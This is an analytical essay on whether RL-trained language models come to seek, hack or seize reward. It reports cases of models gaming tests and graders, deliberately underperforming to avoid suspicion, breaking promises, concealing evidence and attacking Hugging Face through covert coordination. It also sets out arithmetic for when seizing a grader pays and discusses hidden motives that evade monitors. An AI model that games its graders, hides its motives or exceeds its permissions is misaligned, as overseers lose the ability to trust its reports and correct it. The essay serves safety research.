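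One of his examples is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the first bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and the person would have become a little more like someone who pursues reward for its own sake.

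Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, and the robot comes to understand what the button does. Turner doubts it would seize the button, because its choices come from computations about trash. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor, which is bad by its current aims.

Cohen and colleagues start from the same ambiguity, since in their example the box and the camera explain the agent's history equally well. But their agent already aims at reward, whatever that turns out to be, so it has a reason to find out which explanation is true. Turner's robot aims to put trash in cans, so it doesn't matter to the robot which one is true.

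Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for high reward, arguing that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a training maze is the only red object, training favors agents that look for red things just as much as agents that look for reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't treat this as their main purpose.

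Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI would probably still want control of the button, to prevent unwanted changes to its values. A robot that took control for this reason would be seizing reward without being a reward-seeker, because its aim would be to protect its interest in trash.

According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner has since given up part of his argument. In 2022 he assumed that an agent early in training would know nothing about reward, so RL would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models, however, have already been trained on text about reward, graders and RL by the time RL begins. In a later essay, Turner gives this as one reason he now considers reward optimization more likely.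 Another is that models may have learned from this text that clever AIs chase reward, and may then imitate them.

Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't turn a model into a reward optimizer, by which he means an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He thinks most of what people call reward hacking is something else. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test passes the grader's check in an unintended way, but it may not be pursuing the reward signal. As evidence, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence about tampering, but Turner concedes that nobody has comparable data on models that seek reward without tampering with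 the reward mechanism.

Reward-seeking, as defined here, is a weaker condition than Turner's reward optimization. A model is reward-seeking if it writes code in the style it thinks its grader likes, against its users' wishes, even if it would never edit a reward function.

### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for the weaker condition. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether the model's behavior changes too. A belief here is information the model has absorbed in training that affects what it does.

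They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents imply that OpenAI's coding grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loop. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then work on the same programming tasks. The researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions, and calculate

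gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

where *R* is the share of valid solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. A model that follows its users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. Most of the results are in log-odds, log(*R* / (1 − *R*)), because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

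The second preference is essential because a model that learns only that its grader likes comprehensions might reasonably infer that users like them too, and write them to be helpful. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that European Union law prefers comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and began to write comprehensions.

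Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might not believe it, because the claims are false and often absurd (in one set of documents, OpenAI's leadership insists on a style of quotation marks). The model might also suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never show an AI acting on the preference, since a model could copy that behavior.

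To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right target for all three, and the version trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, since it had learned its role least well and the original model already favored the grader.

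### o3 over the course of its training

OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and the increase probably went to RL. The researchers took four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive stages) from an RL run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law.

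Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents, because that should have widened those gaps too.

A separate experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can finish the job only by using it. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader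 rewards honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. The gap was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second scenario, which pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it saw the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it honest. Højmark and colleagues take this as some evidence that the late checkpoint behaves well only when it thinks that good behavior earns reward. In one transcript they selected, the model recalls that leadership treats broken promises as a serious failure, decides that its grader probably checks only whether the tests pass,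 and breaks the promise.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with RL on coding tasks where the models could earn reward by editing the tests, which both learned to do. On list comprehensions, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version.

| Model | Test | Gap toward the grader before | Gap toward the grader after |
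|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late checkpoints | Breaks a promise | 16 points (40% and 24%) | 78 points (87% and 9%) |
| gpt-oss-120b, original and reward hacker | Writes comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, original and reward hacker | Writes comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points |

Kimi's small gap is harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which a model from Moonshot has less reason to care about. The gap is consistent with Redwood's independent observation that gpt-oss-120b took to hacking more strongly than Kimi did. The last two rows compare models rewarded for cheating during RL with models that had no such training. They show that rewarding cheats can make a model care more about its grader in general, but not that more RL always does so. Only the o3 row is evidence about the effect of the amount of RL.

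That row comes from a single training run of one family of models. The run included no safety training, so its models differ from the ones users receive. The growth was clear on short Python problems and the broken-promise task but mixed on more realistic agentic programming exercises. RL may change behavior less in such work, or models may recall the documents less reliably there. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the method had failed.

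The experiment is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during o3's RL, but it offers no evidence about reward seizure because no model had an opportunity to take over a grader. Reward hacking was involved only because Redwood's two models had learned it before the test began.

### What developers find inside newer models

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report on a model's abilities and risks at its release, describe thoughts about graders in Claude models, both in written reasoning and in internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, who review the cards, the reasoning of early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 included guesses about what a grader would probably check, and the snapshots tailored their answers to those guesses. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes in which neither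 the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. Using linear probes, simple statistical tools that detect specific information in a model's internal activity, it found that the model represents easily hacked training environments differently from those that are hard to hack. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unspoken reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than the probe results alone, because it shows that the model was using that representation to earn reward.

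This still doesn't show reward-seeking in the sense used here. A model can use a representation of its grader to work out what a vague task requires, just as a student can think about what an examiner wants and still learn the subject honestly. Reward-seeking also requires the model to follow the grader even against the wishes of the people it works for. A case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. A model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

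Awareness of graders also makes newer models harder to test. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a coding style its grader preferred and one its users preferred, it treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code users would like. A model that really prefers its users would do the same, but so would a reward-seeker that thought this test's graders rewarded loyalty to users. The researchers also quote a model's explicit statement that it should choose users because graders will reward that choice.

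### Cheating on hard tasks

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

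Because of the cheating, METR considers none of its estimates of the task horizon reliable. Its usual method, which treats cheating as failure, gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also cautions that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, according to R&D World.

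Other developers' models also look for shortcuts when they are stuck. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and recent models from Chinese developers 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. The models could read files but not change them, had no internet access and worked on copies of the projects without the later fixes. Nearly every model still looked for an existing answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history for the later fix, then looked elsewhere on the computer for a newer copy of the project or the hidden tests. They rarely did this on easier problems.

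Gui calls the behavior a "learned shortcut" from RL environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, since an agent that found the fix in a poorly cleaned training task would have received full reward for it. But he had no access to the models' training and didn't compare versions with more and less RL, so this remains a hypothesis. He also chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, and his most serious category includes listing installed libraries, which programmers also do for innocent reasons, so his counts could overstate how often the models meant to cheat.

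Smaller experiments show that RL can increase hacking in models that give little sign of thinking about a grader. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned simple grid games into text. Each game has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, taking a shortcut costs points only when a supervisor is present. A model that tracked its grader would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. All four large models took it whether or not the supervisor was there, but the prompt hadn't explained the rules to them.

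Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train open models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on these games. The visible reward rose while the hidden score stayed the same or fell. The models could find a strategy that earned some reward from the start, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Turner described this process, in which reward strengthens what the model already does.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the attempts Gui recorded are reward hacking. They would also count as reward-seeking if the models were following beliefs about the grader that they knew conflicted with the user's wishes, but the actions alone don't prove that they were. None of the models tried to keep control of a scoring process.

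### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some found a way to communicate, and over the following days hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

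OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher examine the records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited.

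The agents soon found a way to get the hidden string without doing the task. But they expected the scorer to also read the record of their work and reject any string they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of them worked on fooling the scorer, disguising the records or changing the target software. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

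As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents did all this work based on a false belief about what their grader would accept. They also recognized that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks. This is reward-seeking under the definition used here, and it is harder to explain as a narrow habit of exploiting tests than anything METR saw in its own evaluation.

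Some details don't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. Agents risked their own tasks in experiments meant to get information for the group. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Agents on the same benchmark can evidently respond very differently to the same opportunity.

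The agents researched reward tampering as well as reward hacking, since several of their projects targeted the scorer and its records. Reward seizure would have required them to keep control of the scorer against resistance from OpenAI's staff. They didn't need to do that to reach the goal Wijk and colleagues describe, which was a passing score on the task at hand.

The investigation's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations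 of such events to ask whether particular RL runs had reinforced the behavior. Until that is known, the incident shows what some agents will do for a score, but not how much of that behavior came from additional RL.

### The case that released models do not game training

Some researchers at AI companies deny that released models game their training by working out how it operates and choosing whatever actions will earn reward, even in unfamiliar settings. The best-known demonstrations of such gaming come from experiments that made it unusually easy and obvious. After those experiments, many researchers thought it could soon become a serious problem in real training runs, but the company researchers say this hasn't happened. They add that models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, which a determined schemer would not do.

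Several findings above are consistent with this. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training. The cheating Gui recorded was concentrated on the hardest problems, as one would expect if models use it as a fallback. Anthropic's monitor found unspoken grader awareness in only a small minority of the Opus 4.8 episodes it sampled. Turner's tampering rate of 8 in 33,000 is very low for a model that researchers were pushing toward tampering.

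A simpler explanation of what people see when they work with these models every day is that the models have learned to make their work look successful. Such a model would oversell an unfinished program because in training nobody could easily tell a finished program from one that looked finished. It would need only a rough sense of what tends to be rewarded, not a theory of where its reward comes from. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, includes this heuristic sense of scoring well in a broad notion of reward-seeking. This motive could produce plenty of reward hacking, but it is a weak basis for seizure because a model needs a definite idea of the scoring process before it can plan to control it.

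The denial is more convincing as a claim that no released model pursues reward consistently everywhere it works than as a claim that released models never act on beliefs about their graders. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the message board and was later released publicly, and the experiment on Fable 5's internal representations suggests that RL can make a model's representation of its grader affect how it earns reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model could seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

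### Motives that training can't tell apart

Even if visible reward-seeking disappears, developers will have to ask what replaced it. Mallen argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would favor for the same reasons. An action leads to rewards, the rewards that follow it add up to its return, training strengthens behavior with a high return, and whatever survives training gets to influence what the model does after release. A model could care about any link in this chain and score equally well. He focuses on three motives:

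- A model that seeks reward on the episode wants the highest score for the episode as a whole.
- A model that seeks return on the action cares only about the reward that follows the action it is taking now.
- A model that seeks influence in deployment wants to be the version that developers release, even if this means giving up reward.

Return is the sum of later rewards, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

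*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

If an agent gets one reward at the end of its work and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and the first two motives lead to the same behavior. They can lead to different behavior when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent gets one point after its second action and another after its fourth. The first action has a return of 2 and the third has a return of 1. The third action's return does not include the point the agent has already received, so a model that seeks return on the action would sacrifice that point for a better chance at the last one.

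Mallen does not claim that training will certainly produce any of the three. A jumble of habits that together earn high scores would fit the training data just as well, and this is close to what Turner expects. So would a schemer, a model that earns reward as a means to some other long-term goal. Mallen thinks a schemer's extra reasoning ("seek reward only because it helps my plan") might disappear during training because it never changes what the model does in training. He expects real models to have a mix of motives.

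The motives differ in how easily developers could detect them. Mallen suggests an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its training process inside an isolated system. A model that cares about reward on the episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will see this and may not release it. A model that wants influence in deployment would decline the offer to avoid detection. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and a model trained against earlier tests may conclude that every such offer is a trap.

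Mallen's main warning is that a series of sensible-looking fixes may produce a less visible motive. A developer that finds a visible reward-seeker will probably train against whatever gave it away. This may remove the motive, but it may also favor a model that hides the motive better, or one that cares more about surviving selection than about reward. Developers in a race are more tempted to train this way, because their alternatives are to release a visibly misaligned model or fall behind.

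The evidence for this is indirect. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders, as one would expect if such training partly teaches models when to behave. They also point out that ordinary remedies may not correct reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that accurately guesses what its grader wants never loses reward for its motive.

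METR similarly regards GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as partly reassuring, because OpenAI detected it, reported it and did not train the model's written reasoning to look innocent. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer such problems, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI shared, one copy of a model tried to instruct another to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR now proposes, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, that risk assessments check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. A drop in cheating would therefore be reassuring only if outsiders could see how the developer had achieved it.

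The three motives also lead to different risks of seizure. A model that cares about a single action could hardly seize power with it, unless it somehow coordinated across many actions. A model that wants lasting influence might behave well for years and then seize power once it was confident of winning, because nobody can replace a model that has total power. Mallen thinks this risk is fairly high if such models are never removed.

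Models that seek reward on the episode might make good guards against one another, because a guard rewarded for reporting misbehavior has little reason to risk that reward for another agent's plan. Cohen argues that a strong agent could still bribe them. Mallen expects the guards to hold until attacks become too subtle for developers to recognize, or until the attacker can persuade a guard that it will be rewarded after the attacker wins. Whether such a model would try to seize its own reward depends on the length of its episode. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover could be its best way to a high score.

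## Over how long a horizon are agents trained to collect reward?

Taking over a scoring process uses time that an agent could have spent earning reward in the ordinary way. An agent that cares only about its score on the current episode has a reason to try it only if enough of the episode would remain afterwards to make up the lost reward. How long the episode must be depends on how much reward ordinary work earns and how likely the takeover is to succeed.

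### When seizure pays

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points per step. Seizing the grader takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and the agent then collects 1 point per step until the episode ends. If it fails, the engineers shut the agent down and it gets nothing. Over an episode of *T* steps, the expected totals are:

honest work = 0.8 × *T*

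seizure = 0.9 × (*T* − 10)

Seizure earns more than honest work when 0.9*T* − 9 > 0.8*T*, or *T* > 90. At 90 steps, both plans earn 72 points. If the probability of success is 0.8, seizure earns 0.8*T* − 8, which is eight points less than honest work for any episode length.

More generally, if honest work earns *h* per step and seizure takes *k* steps and succeeds with probability *p*, seizure pays when *p* is greater than *h* and *T* is greater than *pk* / (*p* − *h*). With *k* = 10:

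| Chance that seizure succeeds | Honest pay per step | Seizure pays in episodes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | never |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | 170 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 90 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 63 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 22 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | never |

Reward seizure becomes worthwhile over the shortest horizon for an agent that is doing badly at its task. This fits Gui's observation that models looked for shortcuts mainly after an honest attempt had stalled.

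The threshold also grows with the time an agent goes without reward while attempting seizure. With the original numbers it is nine times that period, so if the attempt took a month, the episode would have to last more than nine months. Today's agents would presumably also have a poor chance of keeping control of a grader against their developer's engineers. If that chance is lower than the rate of reward for honest work, no episode is long enough.

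The example rewards the agent at every step, but language-model training usually gives a single score at the end. The agent then loses no reward during the ten steps, as long as it has time for them. An agent that expects 0.8 from honest work and 0.9 from corrupting the grader would prefer to corrupt it even in an episode barely longer than ten steps. But it would need to control the grader only until the score was recorded, so this would be reward tampering, not seizure.

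### What METR's task horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the best-known figures about long tasks, and they are easy to mistake for episode lengths. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates them. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of their successful attempts. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

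The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent values by up to 20%. When it added Mythos, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. If a model completes most of these, the test can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

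Individual horizon estimates are uncertain even below that limit. When METR (2026) removed the publicly available tasks from its suite, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%. METR also estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The pace of growth is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

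Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI models as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR revised the measure again on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models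 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Agents do worse on real work than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Mythos reaches 80% success on tasks of about four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a newcomer to the project would take, and an experienced employee would be much faster. Taking control of a grader from people defending it would probably be more like messy real work than METR's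 self-contained tasks, so the lower figures are likely the better guide to whether an agent could do it.

All of these figures measure ability, not how long agents work or their optimization horizon. METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so an agent might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 16. An agent trained with RL to win a simulated game lasting thousands of moves might fail every task in METR's suite and still have learned to sacrifice points early for a larger payoff much later.

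Episode length depends partly on what models can do. Training with a single final score works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, because a task it always fails produces no successful attempts to reinforce. As models become able to complete longer tasks, developers can train on those tasks.

### Shah's argument for short-term reward grabbing

Rohin Shah, who leads artificial general intelligence safety work at Google DeepMind, expects training episodes to stay too short to teach an agent to want control of the world. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he agreed that developers could easily accidentally train a model to be deceptive. But he doesn't expect them to run RL over year-long episodes, and thinks they may use episodes of "a week or a month at most".

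Shah's default prediction is a model that takes every opportunity to hack its reward if doing so would give it a high score after a week, or however long its training episodes lasted. Taking over the world is useful mainly to an agent with a much longer-term goal. Shah thinks people who expect deceptive training to produce such a goal have left out a step in their argument.

In the worked example, the episode has to be nine times as long as the time the agent spends on seizure without earning reward. A week-long episode would leave room for a seizure that took less than about 19 hours, and a 30-day episode for one that took less than 80 hours. That could be plenty of time to corrupt a file that records scores, but it is very little time to gain control of a data center and keep its owners out. The nine-to-one ratio comes from invented numbers, but whatever the ratio, shorter episodes rule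 out more of the plans that require long periods without reward.

Short horizons would also make misbehavior easier to notice. Shah expects developers to see many problems in advance, but acknowledges that an AI system might behave well until it had enough power to succeed. An agent that cares only about this week's score has no reason to wait until next year for a better opportunity.

Shah concedes that a model trained to deceive on short tasks may also deceive on long ones. He finds this plausible and doesn't think anyone has an argument that rules it out, but he doesn't think it should be the default prediction. His figure for episode length is also a forecast, and he gave it as his own opinion, not Google's. He recorded at least part of the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so the forecast was some months old when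 the interview appeared.

### Longer use and longer training

In July 2026, OpenAI described long-running models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. It was explaining how to supervise models in use. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but over a long run a harmful plan could consist of steps that each look acceptable, so a monitor has to follow the whole sequence. The description doesn't give the length of OpenAI's training episodes, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Shah's upper limit.

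A model's ability can carry over to attempts longer than any it made in training. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, trained a small model on mathematics problems that it had never solved in 16 attempts. They cut off each training attempt at 4,000 tokens, a length at which its success rate was zero. When they let the trained model use 16,000 tokens, it solved more problems than models trained with competing methods.

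Fu and colleagues trained another copy with a limit of 8,000 tokens, within which it could sometimes finish. It learned to guess an answer and stop early, and it kept doing so at 16,000 tokens, when it no longer needed to hurry. They suspect that the pressure to finish in time taught it to guess. This fits Shah's expectation that models keep the short-term strategies that training rewarded, although a rushed guess on a mathematics problem is weak evidence about an agent's goals.

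Behavior can also change during a long run. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) had two older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, manage simple simulated systems for 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities near their target levels. The models often did this for tens of steps, then began increasing one quantity without limit and neglecting the other. This looks like the single-minded optimization that worries Cohen, but it lowered the models' reward, which they could see at every step, so a reward maximizer would have stopped. The experiment shows that early good behavior may not last, but it doesn't measure how far ahead training taught the models to look.

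### How much counts as one episode?

Shah's limit is in weeks, but an episode is whatever set of actions shares a reward, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out that it need not match a single transcript. If a developer asks a model to check its finished work for mistakes and scores the check separately, the check is a separate episode even though it is in the same conversation. If a developer gives one score to work that many copies of a model did in separate transcripts, all of that work is one episode.

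Sharing a reward among many agents therefore allows more actions in an episode without making it last longer. A thousand copies working for a day can take as many actions as a single copy would in almost three years. If they share one score, every copy benefits when any of them seizes the reward, and most could keep working honestly while a few made the attempt. A one-week limit would rule out much less for such a group than for a single agent.

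Mallen mainly asks how long an agent believes its episode is once it has enough access to do serious harm. A model that gets its reward after building a single training environment probably could not disempower humanity before then, whereas one that treats its entire deployment as an episode would have far more time. An agent could come to treat its deployment as one episode without ever having trained on a long one, because its training may never have shown it where an episode ends when nobody assigns a score.

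Mallen thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in deployment if it saw no reward in its situation. It might act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. It would then have to guess how long the episode is. Its guess might be close to the length of the episodes it remembers from training, as Shah would expect, or to the length of its current task. Developers who keep updating models after release would set the episode length themselves.

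A short episode doesn't remove every route to a takeover. Agents in different episodes could collude, which Mallen calls a serious concern. He also mentions a more speculative possibility, that an agent looking far beyond its own episode might help with a takeover because it expects future AI systems to win and reward those that contributed.

### Discounting and the final score

Within an episode, the reward scheme determines how much credit an action gets for what happens later. The oldest method is to discount delayed rewards by a factor γ per step. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

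Discounting can make seizure unattractive even in an endless episode. In the worked example, honest work is then worth 0.8 / (1 − γ). Seizure is worth 0.9 × γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ), because its rewards start ten steps later. Seizure wins when

0.9 × γ¹⁰ > 0.8

which requires γ to be above about 0.988. At 0.98, honest work is worth 40 points and seizure about 37. At 0.99, honest work is worth 80 and seizure about 81. A small change in a single setting would be enough to reverse the agent's incentive. If seizure took 1,000 steps instead of ten, γ would have to be above about 0.9999.

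Mallen describes using a single reward at the end of the episode as standard practice for language models. This gives the first action as much credit as the last, so training this way on week-long tasks means training with a week-long optimization horizon.

This scheme becomes very inefficient as tasks get longer. A model that gets each part of a task right with probability 0.9 completes a 20-part task 12% of the time, but a 100-part task only about once in 38,000 attempts. Fu and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio in training shrinks in proportion to *p* raised to the power *n*/2, where *n* is the number of parts and *p* is the chance of getting each one right. In a task they simulated, the first success came after more than 12 million attempts. Ord's point that a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, leads to the same conclusion.

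### Rewards for partial progress

Developers who want to train on long tasks therefore have a strong reason to reward progress along the way. Fu and colleagues propose progressive point matching, which starts from one worked solution to each problem. A separate model breaks the solution into reasoning points, such as the lemmas of a proof and its final answer. A judge counts how many of these points the trained model has reached as it works. The reward for each segment of the attempt is the increase in that count.

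Simple versions of this idea can reward partial progress more than a correct answer. Suppose a solution has four points, three lemmas and the answer, and a model earns a reward of 1 for each point it reaches. It would get 3 for proving every lemma and never answering, but only 1 for finding the answer by a shorter route. Fu and colleagues correct this by also giving credit for any point that later points have made unnecessary, so reaching the answer earns all 4 by any route.

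The method helps most on longer problems. On synthetic mathematics problems with 16 steps between the given information and the answer, a model trained with it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 8% for a model rewarded only for final answers. With 24 steps, the rates were 19% and 9%. With eight steps, the final-answer reward did slightly better, at 68% compared with 65%. These are small models and short tasks by the standards of frontier agents, and Fu and colleagues say the method still needs testing on longer work such as agentic coding.

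Whether this weakens the incentive to seize reward depends on the sum of the rewards. If φ is the judge's count, the rewards for successive segments are φ₁ − φ₀, φ₂ − φ₁ and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the final count. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that, as long as some policy can always reach the goal, the same policies are best under their rewards as under a single reward for the final answer. The partial rewards make learning faster without changing the objective. An agent that could make the judge mark every point as reached would get the full score under either scheme.

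The proof assumes that some policy always succeeds, which is often false on hard tasks. For example, one policy might find the answer 30% of the time and otherwise earn nothing, while another always proves the three lemmas but never finds the answer. Partial rewards favor the second policy, which earns 3 points on average against 1.2 for the first, while a reward for only the final answer favors the first. Partial credit changes the objective here, but not how far ahead the agent looks.

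A developer could use partial rewards to shorten the horizon by crediting each segment only with its own gain. An early action would then earn nothing for making a later gain easier, whether by laying honest groundwork or by tampering with the judge. If an action instead receives credit for every later gain, the incentive to prepare returns. Fu and colleagues' general algorithm doesn't specify how to convert segment rewards into credit for each token, so readers can't tell from the method's name which kind of credit a developer uses.

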